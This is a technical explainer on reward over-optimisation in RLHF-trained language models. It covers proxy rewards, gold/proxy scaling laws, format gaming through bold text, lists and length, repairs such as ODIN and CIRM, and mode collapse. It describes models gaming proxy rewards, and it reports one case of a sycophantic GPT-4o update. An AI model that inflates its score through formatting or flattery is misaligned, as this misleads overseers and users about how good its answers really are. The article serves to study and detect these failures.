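# Format gaming and strategy collapse as signs of reward over-optimisation in fine-tuned language models

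## Proxy rewards and what over-optimisation means

Format gaming and strategy collapse can appear in a language model's answers after developers train it to earn a high score. In format gaming, the model raises its score through the look of its answers, such as their length or bullet points, without making them better. In strategy collapse, the model uses the same approach for nearly every prompt, even where several would work. Researchers study both as possible signs of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. Answers can also become more alike because training has found a good way to answer, so similarity alone doesn't show over-optimisation.

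### How a reward trains a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. It learns these probabilities in pretraining by predicting large amounts of existing text, and it produces a response by drawing one token after another from them. In reward training, researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt and call that distribution the policy.

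A pretrained language model continues text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. The classic method for fixing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they trained the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with no person judging the answers during this stage. Labellers preferred the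 answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

To turn preferences into a number, most reward models rely on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that a person shown two responses picks the first with probability

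P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point advantage raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point advantage raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, and the reward model has to represent their differing preferences with a single score per response.

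Training then seeks the policy π that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy samples, so maximising it shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. The second term, the KL penalty, lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy seldom gave. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of response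 on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, which would otherwise collapse to a single high-reward answer. The objective has an exact solution, the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β), but nobody can compute it directly over all possible texts, so practitioners use approximate methods.

The simplest way to optimise against a reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, without changing any weights. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method used by Ouyang and colleagues, changes the weights in many small steps, making the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable and limiting the size of each step. To set that expectation, PPO uses a value model to estimate the reward still to come. This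 is a separate network, typically about as large as the policy.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and no sampling during training. On each labelled pair, it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived DPO from the same penalised objective, so it still has a reward, implicit in the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the reference policy's. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that paper) and grades each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's mean. The policy shifts towards responses with above-average rewards. Some users omit the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical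 GRPO* (2026) does for mathematics.

The reward need not come from a model of human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a developer can compare the final answer with a known one, or run the code against tests, and base the reward on the result. This verifiable reward avoids the errors of a learned scorer, but its target is narrow. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a check on final answers gives the same mark to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Process reward models partly address this by scoring single steps of reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath*, each token earns credit from the scores of the steps that end at or after it. But process reward models are also learned, so they make errors too. Wang and colleagues also list rubric grading, in which a judge marks an answer against a list of criteria,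 among the evaluators that a policy can exploit.

All of these scores are proxy rewards. Each stands in for a quality that the developer wants but cannot train on directly.

### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Practitioners had long noticed that optimising a proxy reward too far makes a model worse. They usually cite Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the idea of over-optimisation as something one can plot and predict. Measuring the effect with people would have required fresh human judgements at every stage of training, which would have been very expensive, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses,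 then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy alone, by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and then fell.

One example in the paper's appendix is a prompt asking what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers from the policy, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Gao and colleagues warn that single prompts are noisy, and out of 30,000 the top answer was a remark about potholes that the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes errors too, but it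 is a more trusted measure than the proxy, which is all the experiment requires.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed two simple curves. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Then

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α_bon − β_bon d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α_RL − β_RL log d)

Here R is the gold score, set to zero for the untrained policy and scaled by the gold score's standard deviation. The coefficient α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how quickly the gains decay. These βs are unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao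 and colleagues say the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. They have unusually good evidence for the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000 and then found predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With larger proxies, the gold score began to fall later in optimisation. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same value of α fit every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as reflecting different failures. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, part of the optimisation would select for lucky noise, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. They attribute most of the fall to the policy producing kinds of response that were absent from the proxy's training data, where the regularities it learned no longer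 hold.

Over-optimisation is training past the point where quality on the gold measure stops rising with the proxy reward. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the word more narrowly, for a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. The wider definition suits the study of format better, since a useless layout may earn reward for a long time without doing measurable harm.

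Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Over-optimisation improves the proxy score on new prompts as well as old ones, and the problem is what the proxy measures, so testing on held-out prompts with the same reward model will not reveal it. The KL divergence alone will not reveal it either. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. They also note that a policy can drift in directions that affect neither score, or change its behaviour substantially while the KL divergence stays small.

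### How well the curve has held up

The original experiment used one family of models, noiseless labels and a gold model in place of people. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated it with open models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The gold score again rose and then fell when they optimised against a single reward model. Taking the lowest score from five proxies, identical except for their random seeds, prevented the fall for best-of-n, which fits the view that the damage comes from errors specific to each proxy. With a single proxy and PPO, only a KL penalty heavy enough to reduce performance considerably prevented the decline. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that the penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve rather than moving it to a better one, though they suspected that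 this result depended on their settings.

DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarising Reddit posts, at three model sizes and seven strengths of the KL constraint, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. Quality rose and then fell as the trained model moved further from the reference policy. Under loose constraints, it often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for that particular formula.

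The first study left open how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues examined this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory limits the attainable gain to roughly the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL budget and M the number of comparisons. Squaring the number of comparisons would raise this limit by a factor of only about 1.4, and letting K outgrow log M risks over-optimisation. The measured peaks fit the theory well and rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. For the smallest proxy, though, growth in proportion to log M fits about equally well. The study also only selects and reweights responses from a fixed model, leaving policy training and human judges to future work.

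### Two symptoms, and the question they raise

Gao and colleagues illustrate the out-of-distribution failure with length. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, the proxy will reward length beyond the point where it helps. They add that very long answers to questions that called for short ones were a problem in their other experiments. This is an example of format gaming, which means gaining proxy reward through length, markup, layout or stock wording without a matching gain in quality. In an invented example, a user asks which time zone Lisbon is in. Before reward training, the model replies in one sentence. Afterwards, it replies with a heading, four bullet points on the history of European timekeeping and a summary in bold. The reward model scores the second reply higher, although it answers the question no better and takes longer to read.

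Strategy collapse is the concentration of a model's responses on one strategy where several would work. A strategy is a way of answering that a reader can recognise across different wordings, such as solving a problem in code or in prose. For example, in a hundred attempts at a counting problem, a model might argue algebraically in fifty, list the cases in thirty and write a short program in twenty. After training on a reward for correct final answers, it writes a program in ninety-eight. Its accuracy may well have gone up, but it now rarely tries anything else, even on a problem where the program runs too long to finish.

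Developers need symptoms such as format gaming and strategy collapse when they have no gold measure. With one, they could plot the proxy and gold scores and stop optimising where the gold score peaks. But gold measures are expensive. Coste and colleagues report that generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them with both reward models took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and their gold measure was only another model. Human judgement costs far more, and many deployed systems have no agreed gold measure.

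Lambert recounts an episode of this kind from April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it three days later because it endorsed nearly anything users told it. The update had done well on benchmarks, and users had preferred it in live comparisons. Expert testers who read its answers had flagged that it "felt off", but no evaluation measured flattery, so they had no score to support their concern.

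A script can count bullet points, or estimate how many of a hundred responses share a method, without anyone knowing which response is best. Changes in these measurements might therefore be a warning sign of over-optimisation when no gold measure is available, but they can't establish it on their own. The definition of format gaming includes a condition about quality, which a count of bullet points can't test. The definition of strategy collapse has no such condition, so collapse can occur even when the reward is entirely correct.

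## How a reward comes to favour a format

A reward model usually picks up a preference for one format from the comparisons it is trained on. The responses annotators choose contain more lists, bold text and words than the ones they reject, so the model learns to give higher scores to responses with these features.

### The preference in the data

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, searched four large collections of compared responses for seven patterns: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". In Chatbot Arena, members of the public asked questions and chose between two models' answers. GPT-4 made the choices in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 prompts, and in UltraFeedback, a training set. RLHFlow merges many open datasets with mixed labels. The table gives the average word count and the percentage of responses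 with each of the other patterns, first for preferred responses and then for rejected ones.

| | Arena (people) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | RLHFlow (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 | 167 / 140 |
| Bold | 7.6 / 4.5 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 2.4 / 1.7 |
| Lists | 38.8 / 31.7 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 15.0 / 10.8 |
| Emojis | 0.7 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
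| Exclamation marks | 18.5 / 15.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 22.5 / 24.0 | 15.4 / 15.9 |
| Links | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.3 | 3.2 / 2.3 | 2.2 / 1.9 |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 10.9 / 11.7 | 5.6 / 5.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 share most of these preferences and that GPT-4's are typically stronger. Bold text is 2.5 times as common in the responses GPT-4 chose on AlpacaEval as in those it rejected, compared with 1.7 times for people, but the ratio for lists is about 1.2 for both. The gaps in UltraFeedback are smaller for several patterns, perhaps because GPT-4 graded instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately there, but the gap for lists is about as large as in the Arena.

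These counts can't show that format caused anyone's choice. If stronger models both answer better and format more, voters who cared only about content would produce the same gaps. A reward model trained on these choices has the same ambiguity in its data, and training raises the score of any feature that helps predict the choices.

Suppose a reward model could detect only bold text and added a fixed amount w to the score of any response containing it. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model would then give w = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often annotators chose the bold response when only one of the two had any. The RLHFlow shares imply that p is at least 58%, and p = 58% gives a w of about 0.32. That is a slight advantage in a single comparison, but optimisation magnifies it. The exact solution of the penalised objective reweights responses by exp(r/β), so with β = 0.1 the odds of bold text rise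 about 25-fold if responses are otherwise equal in reward. A policy that had used bold text in 2% of its responses would then use it in about a third.

Detecting the asterisks around bold text is easier for a reward model than following a proof to judge it, although the model reads the whole response and could in principle learn to score only the content. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, searched two reward models for the neurons whose activity most closely tracked surface features such as length and bold text. Most of these neurons were in the early layers, which the researchers interpret as a sign of shallow processing rather than deeper analysis of meaning.

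### Measuring the bias with matched pairs

Isolating the effect of format requires holding the content fixed. Zhang and colleagues generated responses to Arena prompts with seven open models, used counts to find those with a given pattern, and removed the pattern to make a second version of each. They built 200 pairs for each of six patterns, excluding length, and recorded how often each judge scored the formatted version higher, counting a tie as half a win. An unbiased judge should give the formatted version a win rate near 50%. The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo and six open reward or preference models of the time.

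| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |
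| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

Two of the list figures are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues also give a breakdown into wins, ties and losses that implies different values, 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr. No people judged these pairs, so the evidence on human preference still comes from the Arena counts.

FsfairX was trained on the RLHFlow data, and its bias has the same direction as the data's for all six patterns, including emojis and exclamation marks, which were slightly more common in the rejected responses. ArmoRM, which combines scores for several qualities, is close to neutral on lists but scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, has a lower win rate for bold text than FsfairX but a higher one for lists.

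A high win rate shows that a preference is consistent but doesn't measure its size. Most reward models output a decimal number and almost never tie, so bolded answers would win nearly every matched pair even if the bonus for bold text were tiny. The average score difference within pairs would show the size of the bonus, and therefore how much better a plain answer must be to overcome it.

### Injecting a bias and training on it

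To see how little data could create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback comparisons. They then added a few matched pairs with the formatted version labelled as preferred, and trained a reward model on the mixture. With no additions, the formatted version won 57.5% of the bold pairs and 51% of the list pairs. Adding bold pairs equal to 0.14%, 0.35% and 0.70% of the data raised the bold figure to 61%, 66% and 88%. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% and 0.70% raised the list figure to 71.5% and 77.5%. The comparison set held at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500 labels. The rest of the data had no bold text or lists, and so no counterexamples. The same additions might have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where the evidence is mixed.

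Zhang and colleagues then optimised against the biased rewards. In best-of-n sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose under the reward model with no injected bias.

Training started from a supervised model that almost never wrote in bold. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts in a single round, with five responses to each from the starting model. Online iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds and drew fresh responses from the updated policy each time. The third method was PPO, and all three used a reward model whose training data had 0.7% bold and 1.4% list examples added. The table shows the share of formatted responses and two measures of performance: the length-controlled AlpacaEval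 win rate, which is statistically corrected for length, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Bold (%) | Lists (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 26.96 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.42 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.06 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.76 | 73.6 |

Iterative DPO produced about as much formatting after its first round, which used a third of the prompts, as offline DPO did with all of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the online loop, in which the reward model keeps scoring new responses from a policy that already uses the format more often.

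The results show that the bias passes from labels to reward to policy, but they don't establish over-optimisation. The AlpacaEval win rate rose along with the formatting, but this is weak evidence of better answers because the judge, GPT-4, also favours bold text and lists, and the win rate is corrected only for length. Mathematical accuracy rose under iterative DPO and fell by about three points under PPO. Heavy formatting also occurred without deliberately injected data. Other teams had trained two public models from the same starting point on larger preference datasets, and one reached 41.5% bold text and the other 57.4% lists.

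### When formatting is legitimate

Formatting often helps. A cook can follow numbered steps more easily than a paragraph, and an annotator who prefers them has made no mistake. Treating 50% as the unbiased result assumes that removing a pattern never makes an answer worse, which is doubtful for some of the examples that Zhang and colleagues print. One prompt asks for five countries beginning with S, and a reader might reasonably prefer a numbered list to a line of names. But another asks for the category of a news headline, and both responses are "Arts & Culture". The preferred one is in bold, which gives the reader nothing extra.

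In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the response's other features are fixed. Lists probably aren't spurious by this definition, since they help on some prompts. But a reward model can still give too many points for a useful feature, or reward it on prompts where it doesn't help. Lamparth and colleagues add that preference data alone can't always separate spurious features from relevant ones, because many different reward functions explain the same choices.

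More telling evidence comes from tests such as RM-Bench, where the better answer is known and the style varies independently. Shinoda and colleagues report that INF, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, picked the better response 92.8% of the time when it was also the more stylish one, and 52.4% of the time when it was the plainer one. For FsfairX, the figures were 88.4% and 49.8%. This fall to roughly chance accuracy shows that style does more than break ties between equally good answers. In an example about autumn leaves, FsfairX scored a long response with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" slightly higher (−3.0312) than a short, correct explanation (−3.0468).

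Zhang and colleagues also show GPT-4 reversing a preference after they added formatting, but their cases are easier to dispute. In one, two responses gave the same correct length for a building's shadow, and GPT-4 at first chose the one with more formal notation. When the researchers put parts of the other in bold, GPT-4 chose that one for its readability. They count this as a failure to recognise the better answer, though a reader who wanted only the length might agree with GPT-4.

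A legitimate preference for a format should also vary with the prompt, favouring it for a set of instructions but not for a one-word answer. Win rates above 95% for bold text on a mixture of prompts allow little such variation. Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs would be more informative if people judged them, or if researchers timed readers looking for a fact in each version. The researchers argue that even a reasonable preference can cause trouble under optimisation, because a policy can add markup more easily than it can improve its content.

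### Separate heads for length and quality

One repair is to have the reward model learn the format preference in a separate output and then discard that output. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, did this for length. Their reward model has two final layers, called heads, on top of a shared network. One produces a quality reward r_Q and the other a length reward r_L. During training, their sum has to predict the annotators' choices, while an extra term pushes length into the second head:

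length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length).

Here ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses, so the loss is smallest when r_Q is uncorrelated with length and r_L is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles so they draw on different features of the shared network. The policy then trains on r_Q alone.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on about 22,000 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. In the test set, people preferred the longer response 66% of the time. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 with an ordinary reward model to −0.03 with the method, while accuracy in predicting the human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

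Splitting the test pairs by length shows a smaller change. When annotators had preferred the longer response, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. When they had preferred the shorter one, it rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, which is still worse than guessing. This may be because the loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, while each test compares two answers to the same prompt. Length can be uncorrelated with reward overall and still affect the score within a pair. The longer responses may also have had other qualities that the model rewarded.

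The trained policies give stronger evidence. Because GPT-4 favours longer answers, Chen and colleagues compared policies with similar average response lengths. At averages of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained with ODIN beat the best ones trained on an ordinary reward, even when the ordinary reward included a length penalty and its policies were tuned more extensively. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's responses when they judged answers of matched length to 60 prompts in each comparison. A heavier KL penalty limited length but lowered the scores.

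ODIN corrects only for length. Zhang and colleagues extended it to bold text and lists by replacing length with a count of each. Bold text was so rare in their data that many batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable and damaged the reward model. They solved this by grouping the pairs that contained the pattern and skipping the extra loss for batches without it. The matched-pair win rates fell from 89% to 50.5% for bold text and from 92.5% to 53% for lists, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer. Deleting every pair that contained either pattern also removed the bias, but discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy in all four categories of the benchmark. They tested the repaired reward model on response pairs and by ranking existing models, so it is still unknown how a policy trained on it would format its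 answers.

### Editing a reward model's neurons

Separate heads require training a new reward model. CIRM, a method Shinoda and colleagues published in April 2026, instead changes an existing one while it is scoring. It targets five features: length in characters, the numbers of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of a response's words that also occur in the prompt. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, the researchers found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with each feature. When the model scores a new response, CIRM replaces each of these neurons' activity with that neuron's median over the examples.

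The reasoning is causal. A response x can affect its reward through its content, and also through the format-related neurons m. An ordinary comparison mixes the two routes. Holding the neurons at fixed values m* gives

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*),

the difference that remains when the format signal is the same for both responses. This works only as far as the chosen neurons carry the format signal and nothing else. A neuron that tracks length might also track useful detail.

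CIRM edited 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. On the RM-Bench pairs where the better response was the plainer one, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. A rival method, which estimates the effect of length from the scores and subtracts it, raised FsfairX's accuracy on these pairs to 80.1%. But it also gave the model a bias against style, cutting its accuracy from 88.4% to 59.6% on pairs where the better response was the more stylish one. CIRM largely avoids this overcorrection but corrects much less.

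Shinoda and colleagues then used the edited reward models to label preference data for DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 41.9% when trained on labels from the edited GRM, compared with 37.5% using labels from the unedited GRM and 40.6% using labels from the 70-billion-parameter model. With Gemma-2-9B, the edit raised the length-controlled win rate by only 0.4 points, while the ordinary win rate and the score on a second benchmark fell slightly. Language models judged all the comparisons, and the researchers acknowledge that such judges may have similar biases.

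The effect on formatting was small. Gemma-2 averaged 14.8 bold markers per response before DPO, 21.2 after DPO with the original GRM, and 20.1 with the edited one. After editing, FsfairX chose the response with more bold text slightly more often. The method's five targets do not include lists, emojis, links or stock openings. The researchers show a response to one prompt in which unnecessary lists decreased anyway, but leave the question of whether this generalises to future work.

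### What a repair can set off

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect occurred in runs without the penalty. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. Features that earn reward often occur together, so when a policy can no longer gain reward from one, training may strengthen another. Shinoda and colleagues may have seen a small case of this with a length penalty on GRM. Gemma-2's answers became shorter, while its exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per response.

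The same edit can have opposite effects on different material. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested removing an internal signal for agreement with the user. One 8-billion-parameter reward model then favoured answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion less often on general-knowledge questions (36.2%, down from 50.0%) but more often on mathematics (88.7%, up from 75.6%). A more transparent option is to build the reward from a written rubric, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does. Developers can then see the weight on each named behaviour and prevent it from having the wrong sign. A bias that the rubric doesn't name is harder for such a reward model to learn, but also harder for developers to find and change if the model does learn it.

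The usual tests can't show whether a repair has worked. Many repairs estimate the weight of a feature on a fixed set of responses and subtract it, so a check for that feature on the same set will always pass. The policy then produces different responses, and the weights may differ on those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, a substitution and an overcorrection can all give the same results on a fixed set, even when the true reward of every response in it is known. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to distinguish these outcomes. They recommend optimising against the repaired reward from at least two reference policies, then reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. Counting lists and bold text as well would extend that check to formats that a length repair doesn't correct.

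## Why optimisation concentrates a model on one kind of answer

The exact solution of the penalised objective explains how a small reward bonus for lists or bold text can make that formatting dominate a model's answers. It also shows that a reward doesn't favour a rare strategy over a common one when both earn the same. In practice, training often narrows a model's answers further than the solution predicts, partly because of how models learn.

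### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses y drawn from π. The derivation in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) takes only a few lines. It begins by defining a candidate policy

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). Z is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J makes the reference policy cancel, which leaves

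J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. The proof works for any reward that keeps these quantities finite, including a badly flawed one.

Z cancels in a comparison of two responses:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

The relative probability of two responses therefore depends only on their reference probabilities, the gap between their rewards, and β.

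### How a small bonus takes over

Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are lists and the rest are prose. The lists and the prose are equally good, but the reward model scores lists 0.5 higher. The odds of a list start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the odds by exp(1), about 2.7, and the share of lists rises to about 40%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by exp(5), about 148, and the share rises to about 97%. The result is the same if quality varies between responses, as long as its distribution is the same for lists and prose.

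The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because changing format adds little KL divergence. A policy that wrote only lists, and otherwise chose among them as before, would have a KL divergence of log 5 (about 1.6 nats) from the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the penalty for this is 0.16, while the average reward rises by 0.4. With β = 0.5, the penalty would be 0.8, so the policy shifts only partly towards lists. The KL divergence from adopting a format completely is the negative logarithm of its original share, so a policy can switch to any format it already used fairly often with little penalty. This is one way behaviour can change substantially at a small KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues warned.

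Best-of-n sampling can produce the same concentration. If 16 responses are equally good and the bonus for lists breaks the tie, the sampler returns prose only when all 16 are prose, so the share of lists is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, again about 97%. The size of the bonus makes no difference here, because best-of-n depends only on which response ranks first. When responses differ in quality, the effect is weaker, because a small bonus changes the result only when the best list and the best prose response score almost equally. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-n runs, the share of lists rose by only about seven percentage points.

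### When two strategies earn the same reward

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with algebra in 45% of its attempts and with code in 5%, and fails in the other 50%. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. As β shrinks, the wrong answers disappear and the optimum approaches 90% algebra and 10% code. The optimum keeps the original 90/10 split among correct answers, whatever the value of β.

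Mode collapse is the loss of all but one or a few of the kinds of output a model could produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that it is often the correct solution to the objective developers have set, so better optimisation or more exploration wouldn't cure it. One common cause is a weak penalty combined with varied rewards. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher is about 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same probability under the reference policy. The other common cause is a reward that scores all correct answers equally when the reference policy strongly favours some of them, because the rare ones then stay rare.

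The equal-reward result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. GX-Chen and colleagues want a policy to give every high-reward response a high probability, and a 90/10 split does not do that. But the split was just as uneven before training, so comparing the model's correct answers before and after would show no narrowing. With a correct pass-or-fail reward, the optimum changes a strategy's share on a given prompt only through its success rate. If a model used algebra in 90% of its attempts and code in the rest, with success rates of 60% and 50%, algebra's share would rise to about 92%. A rise to 98% would need another explanation. For instance, a real model may carry a habit it learned on one prompt over to others, which the formula leaves out because it treats each prompt separately.

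GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment has a similar gap between the formula and the result. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave both answers a reward of 1. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer, in most cases 1, which was likelier under the starting model. The formula accounts for that direction, but its optimum would have kept the original ratio between the two answers, and a run that ended on 2 would have moved the opposite way. Chance differences in early samples, amplified by later updates, could explain such runs.

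Their remedy is to change the reward so that the optimum becomes more even. The method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes the responses above a quality threshold and picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Every other response y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)].

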